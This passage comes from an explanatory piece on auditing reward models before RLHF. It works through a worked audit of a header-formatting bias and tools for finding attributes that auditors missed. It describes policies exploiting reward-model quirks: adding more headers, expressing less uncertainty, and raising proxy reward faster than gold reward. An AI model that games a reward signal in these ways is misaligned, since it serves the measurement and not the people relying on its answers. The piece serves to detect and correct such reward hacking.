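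The auditors first sample 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Headers appear in 40 percent of responses to each prompt, and responses with headers score 0.9 higher on average than responses to the same prompt without them. The within-prompt covariance is 0.4 · 0.6 · 0.9 = 0.216. An earlier run with the same training setup gave a κ of 0.5 for headers, so they forecast that the share of responses with headers will rise by about 11 points. Reweighting the samples at the planned β gives a share of 55 percent and an average header effect of 0.77. The largest weight averages 12 percent of a prompt's total, so the auditors treat the reweighted figures as rough.

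"Do Reward Model Sensitivities Survive Optimization?" measures the effect of headers by rewriting 1,000 responses from each of three sources, using a different prompt for every response. The short training run reaches a KL divergence of 2.5 nats.

| Source | Share of long answers | Effect in long answers | Effect in short answers | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
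| Best-of-16 | 70% | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| Short training run | 80% | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

Within each length group, the effects have a standard deviation of 0.5. The auditors compare the short run with the reference policy:

| Sensitivity | Change | 90% interval | Within 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | +0.17 | 0.12 to 0.21 | No |
| Effect in long answers | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.03 | Yes |
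| Effect in short answers | +0.01 | −0.06 to 0.08 | Yes |

The effects within each length group also pass at best-of-16. Deleting headers and list markers together lowers the score by only 0.04 more than the sum of the separate deletions, so the auditors don't break the effects down by list markers.

The first claim holds, with an average effect of 0.60 on the reference policy's responses. The second claim holds for the effect's sign but not its average size. The auditors can certify the two effects by length to within 0.10, for this reference policy and optimizer up to 2.5 nats. The third claim fails because the share of responses with headers rose from 40 to 53 percent during the short run, with a 90 percent interval of 9 to 17 points for the increase.

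The result also affects how the team should correct the reward model. Subtracting the average of 0.60 from all answers with headers would correct the long ones too little and the short ones too much, so the team could subtract 0.90 from the long ones and 0.30 from the short ones. It would then have to test the corrected reward model in another short run.

The auditors also check two attributes outside the claims. The share of responses that express uncertainty falls from 35 to 24 percent. Accuracy on 500 factual questions falls from 61 to 60 percent, but the 90 percent interval for the change runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 4. They had set a tolerance of 3 points, so they report that they can't rule out a meaningful loss of accuracy. They recommend repeating the audit at 2.5 nats and testing accuracy on more questions before the full run.

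### Cost

An audit like this takes more compute than scoring a fixed benchmark. Wang and colleagues report that their 54 main runs, which trained a small model for 200 steps each, took 770 GPU-hours. That is about 14 GPU-hours per run, so a run of 30 steps would take about 2. All the sampling, scoring and reward model training in the study took less than 100 GPU-hours.

A short run takes far more compute with a large model, but still only a fraction of what the full run takes. Auditors can start with the covariances, which take less compute. If these already predict an unacceptable rise in headers, the team can change the reward model before starting a training run. A short run is a poor basis for ranking reward models by final quality, since such rankings reversed in some of Wang and colleagues' experiments.

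### Attributes missing from the list

A more serious objection is that auditors can only check the attributes they think of. Two methods from 2026 search for attributes auditors may have missed. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to compare two responses and propose specific behaviors that could explain the difference in their scores. It tests each proposal by adding the behavior to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score.

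Between 38 and 48 percent of the trained models' proposals passed both checks, depending on the model and the reward model. For GPT-4o, which had no special training, the rate was 35 to 38 percent. If each check were an independent coin toss, 25 percent would pass. These tools are therefore useful for generating hypotheses, but auditors have to test every one. Passing is also weak evidence of how large an effect is, and a rewrite may change more than the intended behavior.

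In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model write each suspected pattern as a small program that returns yes or no for any text. They keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, then edit those patterns out of texts to see whether a classifier relies on them. Of ten patterns found in one dataset, the classifier BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, so a pattern in the training data doesn't necessarily affect every model trained on that data.

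For reward models, they applied only the first stages, to the preference data in RewardBench 2. They found correlations in the data but didn't test whether any reward model rewards the patterns. The programs would still be convenient for an audit, because auditors could run them on responses from before and after training to see which patterns have become more common.

Auditors who search only the reference policy's responses could miss behaviors that are rare before training, so they should also search the responses from best-of-n and the short run. They can then compare proxy reward with gold reward on those responses, a check that doesn't need a list of attributes. If the proxy reward rises much more than the gold reward and the listed attributes don't explain the gap, the list is probably incomplete.

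### Retraining the reward model

Developers may replace the reward model soon after an audit, and even a targeted edit can change other sensitivities. In Wang and colleagues' edited reward models, sensitivities that an edit was not meant to change moved by about 0.07 standard deviations, so a tolerance of 0.05 would often be too strict after such an edit.

New preference labels could cause larger shifts. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful working conditions might push many annotators' choices in the same direction. If so, collecting more labels wouldn't average the bias away. They propose testing this but have no evidence for it yet.

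Much of an earlier audit remains useful after the reward model is retrained. Auditors can score the same original and edited responses with the new model and apply the same equivalence test to the change in effects between the two models. This comparison requires no new rewrites or training runs. If the effects have changed by more than the tolerance, the old certificate no longer applies. Even if they haven't, auditors still need a new short run, because small differences elsewhere in the reward could lead the policy to different responses.
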